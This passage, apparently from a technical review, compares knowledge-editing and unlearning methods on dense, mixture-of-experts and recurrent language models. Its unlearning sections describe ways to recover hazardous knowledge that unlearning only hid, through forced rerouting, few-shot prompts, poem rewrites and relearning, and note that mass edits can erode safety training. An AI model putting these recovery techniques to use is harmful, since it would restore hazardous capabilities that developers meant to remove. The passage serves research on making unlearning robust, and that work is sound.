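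One of the additional tasks was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Tracing was no better a guide to where to edit in this task, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove knowledge by first locating it. But the task measured only the model's answers to prompts. Location might matter more in a stricter test of whether the fact was still readable inside the model or came back after fine-tuning. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise corrupting the subject, as in tracing itself, but that task has little practical use.

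Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Because each layer adds to the same hidden state, a large enough addition at any of many layers could push the final answer toward "Rome". On this view, the place where a fact is stored is only one of several that could have stored it.

### What tracing is still good for

Tracing results averaged over many facts still helped researchers find the last subject token and, in Mamba, the depth after which edits stop generalizing. Tracing can therefore rule out sites that are too late, even if it can't identify the best remaining layer for a particular fact.

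Later work on choosing layers is consistent with this. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024), locating only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, gave edits about as good as locating all of them. The paper attributes this to similar facts lying in similar places, but the result would be the same if each fact's exact location hardly mattered. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead of causal tracing to estimate which single layer would work nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact.

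Another approach is to examine a model after the edit. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each attention and MLP layer, then compared these contributions before and after editing. They tested ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and stating the new fact in the prompt on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. They also compared successful MEMIT edits with failed ones.

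In successful edits, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, even when the method had rewritten only earlier MLPs. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which attention extracts information that earlier MLPs have added. An edit can therefore affect the answer through components whose weights it did not change.

Attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppressed the original answer, so the old fact may still be present. In one test with LLaMA-2 7B that used prompts casting doubt on the new fact, ROME's success rate was 3%, compared with 100% on the original prompts.

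Cao and colleagues used their findings to build a method that adjusts activity in the middle and late layers without changing the weights. It scored 97% to 100% on the two doubt tests in both models. They call it architecture-agnostic, but both models are transformers, and the experiments cover only 120 single edits per dataset.

### The consequences of a changed fact

An edit may succeed on its own prompt without changing the facts that follow from it. Cao and colleagues measured this on 120 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks related facts. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2 7B. The multi-hop questions combine the new fact with another one.

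| Method | New fact | Multi-hop test 1 | Multi-hop test 2 | Other facts about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 20% | 4% | 53% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 18% | 3% | 41% |
| New fact in the prompt | 93% | 6% | 0% | 86% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 82% | 7% | 25% | 33% |

A model can learn separately that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in France. An edit that changes the city to New York may therefore leave the country unchanged. But some of these failures probably come from weak reasoning in an older model, since stating the new fact in the prompt didn't help with multi-hop questions (those that require combining facts) either.

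The last column points to a problem with the edits themselves. The value vector that ROME and MEMIT rewrite also carries the subject's other attributes, and after a ROME edit, the model answered correctly on only about half of the tests of other facts about the same subject. CounterFact's specificity test would miss this damage because it covers different subjects.

### Why edits fail as they accumulate

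A single edit does little harm to a model's general ability, but a long series can ruin it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME on four random sets of 1,000 facts, edited one after another. No subject appeared twice in a set, so conflicting edits to the same subject could not explain the forgetting. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) report in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that earlier work found ROME and MEMIT severely damaged models within a few hundred sequential edits.

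One cause is the overlap between keys described in the theory section. Because of this overlap, each edit slightly shifts other facts, including those edited earlier, and the shifts add up over thousands of edits.

Editing also increases the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, changing MLPs in layers 4 to 8. With MEMIT, the norm rose to more than ten times its original value and never fell, even for one edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports steady growth with four types of editing method in GPT-2 XL, while the norms of the unedited matrices stayed the same.

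Growth matters because it changes each layer's share of the hidden state. Suppose one layer contributes a vector *a* and the rest of the model contributes a vector *b* of equal length, at right angles to *a*. Each supplies half of the squared length of the sum. If *a* becomes ten times longer, *b* supplies only about 1%, and very little of *b* remains after the final normalization step rescales the sum. In the unedited Llama model, layer 8's MLP output accounted for about 1% of the total norm of all the layers' outputs. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, it accounted for almost 40%, and the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. This growth helps the edits succeed because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model, but the model relies on those other layers for other tasks.

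A third cause is that editing methods raise the probability of the new answer too far. The unedited Llama model gave its correct answers an average probability of 49%, whereas a batched version of ROME gave edited facts 99%. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped the search for a value vector as soon as the new answer became the most likely one, and added a penalty on the total change to the matrix. After 10,000 edits, plain MEMIT had an efficacy of 49.7% on Llama 3 8B, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. The two changes together raised efficacy to 88.8% and kept general ability close to that of the original model. Specificity was still only 60%, so many neighboring facts had probably changed even though the broader tests looked normal.

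### AlphaEdit's protected directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, went further than MEMIT's balance between old and new facts and tried to restrict edits to directions that old facts don't use. Their method, also called AlphaEdit, has three steps:

1. Collect the keys *K*₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which shows how heavily the layer uses each direction.
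2. Keep only the directions with almost no use, and build a matrix *P* that projects any vector onto them.
3. Find an update Δ that stores the new facts, and add Δ*P* to the weights instead of Δ.

Because *P K*₀ = 0, the layer's outputs for the old keys stay the same:

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *W K*₀

To choose Δ, AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖Δ*P*‖² + ‖Δ*P K*ₚ‖²

where *K*₁ and *V*₁ are the keys and values of the new facts and *K*ₚ contains the keys from earlier edits. The last term discourages the update from disturbing those edits, but unlike the projection it doesn't forbid it.

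In the two-key example from the theory section, if the sample contains only the common fact at (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves one direction free for edits, (0.8, −0.6). An exact edit at (1, 0) along that direction leaves the common fact unchanged. The rewording at (0.96, 0.28) still receives 75% of the intended change, and the rare fact at (0.8, −0.6) receives 125%. AlphaEdit is thus an extreme version of ROME's covariance weighting that fully protects sampled keys and gives no protection to any others.

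In real layers, even the sampled keys are only approximately protected. They have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treated directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused.

They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with these results:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
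| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% |
| | MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

Llama 3 also kept its scores on six general tasks through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the other methods brought those scores close to zero by 2,000 edits. But AlphaEdit lowered specificity by 8 to 22 points, so the sampled keys evidently do not cover many neighboring facts.

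### Where AlphaEdit breaks down

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalization and specificity scores, but not the reported quality of the edited models' text. A fault in the published code seemed to explain why the unedited models produced incoherent text. The edited models' text was still incoherent after the researchers worked around that fault, and they couldn't determine whether another fault or the editing itself was responsible.

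The tests also continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models, again about the same as a coin toss, possibly because the edits had used up the free directions. General ability declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000. A developer who only meant to update facts could therefore weaken a model's safety training.

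The exact limit is uncertain. GPT-J's efficacy returned to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that this may be an artifact of the evaluation. They measured 48.5% efficacy for GPT-2 XL at 10,000 edits, whereas Gupta and colleagues had measured 88.6% with the same method and batch size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) supports the broader finding that a limit exists, reporting that Llama 3's internal activity had drifted noticeably from its original pattern after 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

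AlphaEdit transferred well to Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama models, but not to Phi-3 or Gemma-2, where efficacy after 2,000 edits was 49% and 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect architectural causes in both. For Phi-3, they point out that it stores some weight matrices joined together. A problem with the software or the test seems more likely, because joining matrices changes how software must address them but not what they compute, and Phi-3 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in this test even before editing.

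The explanation for Gemma-2 is more plausible. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each MLP before adding it to the hidden state, so an edit that changes the MLP's output does not change the hidden state by the same amount. The normalization would also limit how much influence an edited layer could gain by growing. But the researchers did not adapt AlphaEdit to the extra normalization, so they haven't shown that it caused the failure.

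### Editing a mixture-of-experts model

In an MoE model, each expert has its own matrix of keys and values. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes such a layer as many associative memories that the router combines differently for each token:

*v* = Σ *g*ₙ *W*ₙ *k*ₙ

The router gives expert *n* the weight *g*ₙ, which is zero for experts it doesn't select. Suppose an editor changes only one expert, which has a weight of 0.25 on the edited prompt. That expert's output has to change by four times as much as the layer's output needs to. If the expert's weight is 0.1 on a reworded prompt, that prompt gets at most about 40% of the intended change, or none if the router doesn't select that expert.

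An edit can also change routing in later layers. Each router scores the experts by comparing its input *u* with a vector for each expert. If an edit in an earlier layer changes *u* by δ*u*, the scores change by *E*ᵀδ*u*, where the columns of *E* are the expert vectors. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a small change can swap one for the other. The text then passes through different weights, which the editor never touched. This can also affect unlearning, and it has no equivalent in dense models.

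Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, designed an editor to limit both problems. It works as follows:

1. For each expert, run 100,000 samples of text through the model, find the directions that the expert's keys rarely use, and build a projection *P*ₙ onto them, as in AlphaEdit.
2. For each new fact, search for a layer output that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Choose an expert and calculate how much of the desired output the other experts leave unsupplied. Solve for the change to this expert that best fills the gap, with a penalty on large changes.
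4. Repeat step 3 for the other active experts in random order, over several passes.
5. Project each expert's change with its *P*ₙ and add it to the weights.

In a layer with 128 experts, solving for all of them together would involve a system 128 times as wide as the system for one expert, so MoEEdit updates them one at a time. Its projection keeps each expert's output nearly unchanged on the sampled text, so later routers receive nearly the same input for that text.

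The researchers made 1,000 CounterFact edits to each of two MoE models. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, and GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32. Each cell in the table lists efficacy, generalization and specificity in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13 / 15 / 84 | 12 / 15 / 85 |
| Fine-tuning | 81 / 64 / 41 | 83 / 58 / 56 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 82 / 23 / 71 | 74 / 43 / 60 |
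| AdaLoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 52 / 50 / 48 | 62 / 55 / 44 |
| UnKE (an editor for dense models) | 89 / 83 / 48 | 78 / 44 / 74 |
| MoEEdit | 99 / 94 / 81 | 96 / 44 / 81 |

MoEEdit was clearly best on Qwen3. On GPT-OSS, it did well on efficacy and specificity, but fewer than half of its edits carried over to rewordings, and ordinary fine-tuning beat it by 14 points. This may be because the researchers edited five layers in Qwen3 and only one in GPT-OSS. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used MoEEdit as a baseline for editing lookup tables, and MoEEdit reached 99% efficacy but only 67% generalization.

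Gu and colleagues measured routing changes in Qwen3 by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after editing by the number chosen at either time. MoEEdit scored 87% to 90% in later layers, which means about seven and a half of a token's eight experts stayed the same on average. UnKE scored 42% to 52%. Fine-tuning scored 24% to 31%, and the lower figure means about three of the eight experts stayed the same. Without its projection, MoEEdit scored about 73%.

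The projection therefore stabilizes routing, but even without it, MoEEdit disturbed routing far less than the other methods. The ablation measured only routing, so it doesn't show how much stable routing contributes to better edits. The comparison also lacks MoE versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the dense-model editors closest to MoEEdit. Most of the methods MoEEdit outperformed are forms of fine-tuning.

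### Separating the architecture from the editor

Most of the large differences in these experiments come from changing the editing method while keeping the model fixed. On Llama 3 8B, switching from MEMIT to AlphaEdit raised efficacy after 2,000 edits by 33 points. Stopping the search earlier and limiting weight growth also kept MEMIT from failing on the same model. A poor result with one editor is therefore weak evidence that an architecture is hard to edit.

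Changing the model can matter just as much as changing the editor. MEMIT's efficacy was 66% on Llama 3 and 99% on GPT-J, although both are dense transformers. Most released models also differ in training, which could explain part of that gap.

The MoE results are better evidence of an architectural effect, because routing can change only in a model with a router. They don't show that MoE models are harder to edit overall. After 1,000 edits with MoEEdit, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about the same on efficacy and specificity as the dense model Qwen2.5-3B did after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. None of these studies compared dense and MoE models with matched training, and none made thousands of edits to a recurrent or hybrid model.

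For correcting simple facts, Hase and colleagues' work removes one reason to prefer an architecture whose facts are easier to trace, at least among transformers like the two they tested. It is unknown whether their result also applies to skills or broader bodies of knowledge. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that editing research concentrates on facts with a subject, relation and object because they are the easiest to test.

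## Unlearning experiments on dense and mixture-of-experts models

Someone editing a fact has a new answer to write into the model. Someone removing knowledge has nothing to put in its place, so most unlearning methods fine-tune the model toward two goals at once. They minimize

*L*(θ) = *L*_f(θ; forget set) + λ *L*_r(θ; retain set)

where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss *L*_f falls as the model does worse on the forget set, the retain loss *L*_r falls as it does better on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Four methods appear in most experiments:

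- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the forget set becomes less likely. In its basic form it has no retain loss.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the original answers relative to the model before unlearning, which keeps the loss bounded.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a layer so that text from the forget set produces activity in a random direction.

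Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it can keep changing the weights until the model writes nonsense. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, tested several methods on four dense models. On the larger of two TOFU forget sets, gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO all scored well on forgetting, but the models' utility fell to between 0 and 0.21. In Llama 3.1 8B, NPO scored 0.97 for forgetting with a utility of zero. A model that can't answer anything will pass a test of forgetting, so the forgetting score means little without the utility score. Since unlearning can also ruin a dense model, a collapse in an MoE model is evidence about its architecture only if dense models lose less utility under the same method.

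### A pilot study of two MoE and two dense models

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It applied all four methods to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to two dense models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The goal was to lower accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, without lowering it on MMLU. Both tests offer four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%, and the ideal result is a WMDP score near 25% with an unchanged MMLU score.

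The researchers let each method update all the weights, tuned its settings, and plotted the best result for each model. In most of the MoE results, MMLU scores fell sharply, while WMDP scores fell less than they did in the dense models.

The WMDP half of this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the plot shows drops in accuracy. Qwen1.5-MoE started at 41.9% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 38.0%, so they could fall by only 17 and 13 points before they reached the level of guessing. A dense model that started higher had further to fall. The MMLU losses are better evidence. For gradient ascent, Zhuang and colleagues also varied which weights the method could change:

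| Weights updated | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

In the "routers only" runs, accuracy on WMDP fell to chance even though the experts' weights did not change. An MoE model can therefore fail a test of hazardous knowledge while its experts still store everything they did before.

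Adding a retain loss didn't preserve Qwen1.5-MoE's general ability. With gradient difference, the model scored 29.6% on WMDP and 29.7% on MMLU, both close to guessing.

The pilot study gives good reason to suspect a problem specific to MoE models, but not enough evidence to determine how large the problem is, because the dense results appear only as points on a plot and the four models differ in size, training data and developer.

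### How routing can hide knowledge

Zhuang and colleagues looked for the cause in the routers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite sends each token to 6 of 64 experts in a layer. On text from the WMDP forget set, about 6 to 9 experts per layer handled most of the tokens. As gradient ascent went on, the model routed fewer and fewer tokens to those experts, and the forget loss fell.

In their explanation, training can raise the error on a hazardous question by erasing knowledge from the regular experts, or by sending the question to experts with little knowledge of the subject. Rerouting is often the easier change, because one small matrix controls access to every expert in the layer. Once the tokens go elsewhere, the regular experts no longer receive training signals from them and keep their hazardous knowledge. Training instead changes the replacement experts, which had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so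 they lose other abilities and the MMLU score drops.

Freezing the routers doesn't prevent this, because changes to the experts in one layer still alter the input to later routers. MoEEdit is designed to limit the same effect when editing facts.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that freezing the routers during unlearning helps little. They used RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the experts chosen for retain-set text before and after unlearning. About 4.8 of a token's 8 experts stayed the same without any constraint, compared with about 5.8 when the routers were frozen. Accuracy on retained knowledge was 35% without freezing and 32% with it.

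Zhuang and colleagues measured routing on the forget set, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured it on the retain set. A routing change on the forget set may hide the unwanted knowledge, while one on the retain set damages everything else, and a method can fix either problem without fixing the other.

### Unlearning a single expert

SEUF, the remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose, confines unlearning to one expert:

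1. Run a sample of forget-set text through the model and record the average weight that the routers give each expert.
2. Select the expert with the highest average in the whole model.
3. Apply any of the usual unlearning methods, but update only that expert and its router.
4. Add an "anchor" loss that keeps the router choosing that expert.

The anchor loss is ‖*g* − *a*‖², where *g* lists the router's weights for the experts in the layer, and *a* is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the others. The whole procedure updates about 0.06% of the model's parameters.

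Adding SEUF to gradient ascent raised Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score after unlearning from 33.9% to 50.1%, with almost the same WMDP score. Adding it to RMU raised MMLU from 35.6% to 53.5%, while WMDP stayed near 25%. SEUF also helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite keep more general knowledge with all four methods, although the gain with NPO was only about one point.

The selected expert may not be where the knowledge is stored. The researchers also applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this left WMDP at 35.1%, so the choice of expert mattered. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it lowered WMDP to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.6% that SEUF reached. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, the selected expert worked better in both models.

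Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a DeepSeek model that had unlearned people from RWKU. They optimized 400 prompts, for up to 5,000 steps each, to make the model begin its reply as if it were going to answer. The forgetting score stayed at 0.01. This suggests that the unlearning resists prompts of that kind, but the attack did not change the weights or the router. SEUF leaves more than 99.9% of the parameters unchanged, so if the knowledge was stored in several experts, most of it is probably still in the model.

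### Constraining the router

Zhu and colleagues take the opposite approach in GRIP, which lets unlearning change every expert but restricts changes to the routers. Since an expert's score is the product of its router vector and the input *x*, GRIP allows a change *u* to that vector only if

- *u*·*x* = 0 for retain-set inputs that originally used the expert, and
- *u*·*x* ≤ *τ* for the other retain-set inputs, where *τ* is the gap between this expert's score and the lowest score that earned a place.

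If the lowest-scoring expert chosen for an input scored 1.4 and an unchosen expert scored 0.9, the unchosen expert's score can rise, but only by less than 0.5, so that it doesn't displace the chosen one. When the researchers instead fixed every score, WMDP accuracy fell only to 38%, compared with 24% under this looser rule.

Checking the whole retain set at every step would take too long, so GRIP enforces the rule on one batch at a time, which adds 71% to training time. A faster version, which adds 21%, lets the routers drift during unlearning and then solves for a correction that restores their original scores on the retain set.

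The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and then on retained knowledge. Zhu and colleagues ran each method until it caused roughly the same amount of forgetting.

| Method | No constraint | SEUF | GRIP during training | GRIP after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26% / 32% | 27% / 44% | 24% / 51% | 26% / 55% |
| NPO | 33% / 48% | 34% / 53% | 29% / 62% | 25% / 59% |
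| RMU | 26% / 35% | 25% / 58% | 24% / 65% | 28% / 66% |

GRIP kept more knowledge than SEUF in every row of the table. Zhu and colleagues also report a dense model that scored 28% on the hazardous questions and 70% on retained knowledge. They took those figures from earlier papers on other models, so the remaining gap of a few points can't be attributed to architecture.

In their comparison on Qwen1.5-MoE, GRIP had a retention score of 61% to 63%, compared with 53% for SEUF. But Zhuang and colleagues measured only 59.8% on MMLU for the same model before any unlearning, so the two papers probably don't measure retained knowledge in quite the same way.

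### Do the old experts still know?

If unlearning only reroutes questions, sending them back to their old experts should restore some answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an attack they call expert forcing, which makes the model use its pre-unlearning experts for forget-set questions whose routing had changed. They also tried two attacks that need no access to the weights: putting five examples in the prompt, and rewriting the question as a poem. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions.

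| Model | Normal | Old experts forced | Five examples | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE, no constraint | 26% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| MoE, SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| MoE, GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| Dense reference | 25% | – | 27% | 28% |

Forcing the unconstrained model to use its old experts raised accuracy by 11 points, which is direct evidence that rerouting had hidden some of the knowledge. With GRIP, the increase was 3 points, which Zhu and colleagues consider within the noise. They call these increases recovery rates, but they are differences in accuracy, not shares of the lost knowledge.

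The prompt attacks worked about as well as expert forcing, so an attacker could recover some of the hidden knowledge from the unconstrained MoE model without controlling the router or even having the weights. The attacks recovered less from the dense reference than from any of the MoE models. This is consistent with unlearning being more fragile in MoE models, although a controlled test would need dense and MoE models with the same training.

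### Experts that the retain set rarely reaches

A third group traced part of the damage to the retain set. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, start from the fact that an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With gradient difference, the gradient that reaches an expert is

−*p*_f *ḡ*_f + λ *p*_r *ḡ*_r

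where *p*_f and *p*_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that the expert receives, and *ḡ*_f and *ḡ*_r are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert receives 40% of the forget-set tokens but only 2% of the retain-set tokens. The pressure to forget then has 20 times the weight of the pressure to retain, if λ is 1. Setting λ to 20 would restore the balance for this expert, but it would also multiply the retain pressure on every other expert by 20.

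Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, updates only the experts that receive an unusually large share of the forget set. It then gives more weight to retain-set tokens that pass through those experts. They tested it on the same two MoE models as the pilot study. The WMDP score here is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
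|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE, full method | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

TRACE lowered each model's MMLU score by less than 1.5 points. Most of the improvement over gradient difference came from choosing which experts to update. Reweighting the retain set, the step the gradient analysis was meant to justify, added only one or two points.

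This result conflicts with that of Zhuang and colleagues, who reported that unlearning one expert worked best. When they unlearned three experts in different layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU fell to 28.5%. The results may differ because they used gradient ascent for that test, while TRACE has a retain loss to limit the damage. The number of experts worth changing seems to depend on the method as much as on where the model stores the knowledge.

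In their main tests, Xie and colleagues used a retain set of Wikipedia articles (WikiText), which activates different experts from the hazardous text. When they instead used harmless text about biology and cybersecurity, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE, without any special treatment of experts or routers. Much of the apparent difficulty of unlearning in MoE models may therefore come from retain sets that never reach the experts at risk of damage.

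Retain data matters in dense models too. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed facts about the Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. The original model answered 51.1% of their retained questions correctly. After gradient difference, it answered 23.8% correctly with an older dataset and 45.2% with a new one that included closely related facts to keep. Unlearning with the new dataset also removed more of the targeted facts.

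TRACE's results on a second benchmark, MUSE-Books, are hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues used it to remove the text of the Harry Potter novels from Qwen3-30B-A3B, with pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. The score for retained knowledge rose from 62.5 in the original model to 66.0, because the method trains on the retain set and the model learned new things from it. The privacy score is even harder to interpret, because its ideal value is 0 and the original model, which had forgotten nothing, already scored 0.

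The main experiments on SEUF, GRIP and TRACE don't include a relearning test. In dense models, fine-tuning can quickly undo RMU. Relearning tests are probably the most important missing result for MoE models with public weights, since fine-tuning could restore the old routes as well as the old knowledge.

### Dense models also differ from one another

Unlearning results can vary widely even among dense models. Prenkaj and colleagues' method, CRU, freezes a model's weights and adds small networks that reduce selected activity in the last four layers when the input concerns the forget set. With the same selection threshold, its forgetting score on the smaller TOFU forget set was 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.57 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.39 for Phi-3 Mini, all of which are dense transformers.

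CRU leaves all the original weights in place, so anyone who has the model's files can bring the knowledge back by removing the added networks. Prenkaj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the knowledge is gone, because CRU resists adversarial questions.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared editing and unlearning in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. The models come from six families by the paper's count, but all are dense transformers, and five are Qwen models or descend from them, so the study is better evidence about size than about architecture. Larger models needed more training examples to change, but they lost less unrelated knowledge and stayed more consistent.

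Luo and colleagues' version of unlearning is also closer to correction. They trained each model toward a replacement fact and tested it with four-choice questions about the updated knowledge. With ten training examples, Llama 3 8B scored 25% after editing and 16.7% after unlearning. A model that had completely lost the old fact and was guessing would score about 25%, so the editing score isn't evidence that the model learned the new fact, and neither score measures how much of the old one remained.

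A larger difference between models appears in Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, a study of models that process both images and text. The researchers taught each model about 60 invented people and then tried to make it forget five of them. One method updates only the weights that matter most for visual information. The table gives the share of questions about personal attributes that each model still answered correctly after this method:

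| Model | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 32.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 50.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.5% | 62.8% |

LLaVA and the largest Qwen model forgot similar amounts, but their scores for the people they were meant to remember differed by 31 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that architecture determines how much useful knowledge a model loses during unlearning.

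The evidence doesn't support such a general claim. The retention score covers attributes of the other 55 invented people, such as their addresses and dates of birth, and doesn't measure general knowledge or reasoning. The Qwen model also forgot a little more than LLaVA. Across the three Qwen sizes, models that forgot more also retained less, and a line through the results for the two that forgot least suggests that a Qwen model would retain about 69% if it forgot only as much as LLaVA. That would reduce the gap to about 25 points, which is still large. But the two families differ in their training data, language models and image processing, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

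Size alone could make as much difference within a model family. Gradient ascent barely changed LLaVA-1.5 7B, which kept 97.6% accuracy on the people it was meant to forget and 99.7% on those it was meant to retain. The 13B version's accuracy fell to 54.8% and 66.5%, respectively.

This study and Peleg and colleagues' work also show that direct questions can miss knowledge that survives unlearning. After a related method that updates weights important for language, Qwen3-VL 4B was tested on facts about forgotten people that it had known in both directions. It could still give the right attribute when given the person in 40% of cases, and name the person when given the attribute in all of them. Even with the better training data, RMU left 8% of the Challenger facts in Llama 3.2 3B accessible through direct questions but 96% through reversed ones. WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test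 for this, so the models in the MoE experiments may have forgotten less than their low scores suggest.

### The missing tests on recurrent models

No published study appears to have tested unlearning on Mamba, RWKV or any other purely recurrent language model. Papers on "forgetting" in Mamba usually concern its recurrent state, the memory it updates as it processes text, rather than the knowledge stored in its weights. *Characterizing Mamba’s Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) examines which kinds of information are lost from this state, and *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that Mamba-based models have trouble clearing earlier tokens from it.

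Researchers have tested unlearning on some newer designs, so the gap isn't simply due to a lack of interest in them. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses TOFU and RWKU to test it on LLaDA and Dream, the text-diffusion models from the earlier editing experiments.

The evidence on hybrids is less clear. Peleg and colleagues included Qwen3.5-9B among their three models, and *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) also used it. Smaller Qwen3.5 models, such as those in Afendulev and colleagues' work, are hybrids, so this one probably is too. But these papers compare unlearning methods and training data. Neither compares the model with a transformer that had the same training, or separates the effects of its attention and recurrent layers.

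Nobody therefore knows whether knowledge is easier or harder to remove from a recurrent model than from a transformer, or whether it returns faster after fine-tuning. The editing results on Mamba don't answer these questions, because an edit can succeed by overriding a fact that remains in the weights. Results from MoE models don't apply to recurrent models either, because the rerouting problem requires a router.

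Mamba might have a similar problem. Training could lower the forget loss by changing the gates that let information about a subject reach the end of a prompt, without changing the weights that supply it. The model would then fail direct questions but still store the answers. No experiment has tested for this.

There is no obvious technical obstacle to testing existing unlearning methods on Mamba. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO need only a model's output probabilities and gradients, and RMU needs a hidden state to redirect. Mamba has all of these. Nvidia's matched transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 models would make a good first comparison. Researchers could teach all three models about the invented authors in TOFU, make them forget some of those authors to the same degree, and then fine-tune each model to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

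## Training models so that chosen knowledge sits in removable parts

Unlearning starts from a finished model, in which training has already mixed the unwanted knowledge with everything else. A developer who knows in advance which knowledge may need to be removed can instead control where the model stores it during training. If a model's knowledge of virology ends up in a few designated weights, the developer can remove it later just by setting those weights to zero.

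### Gradient routing

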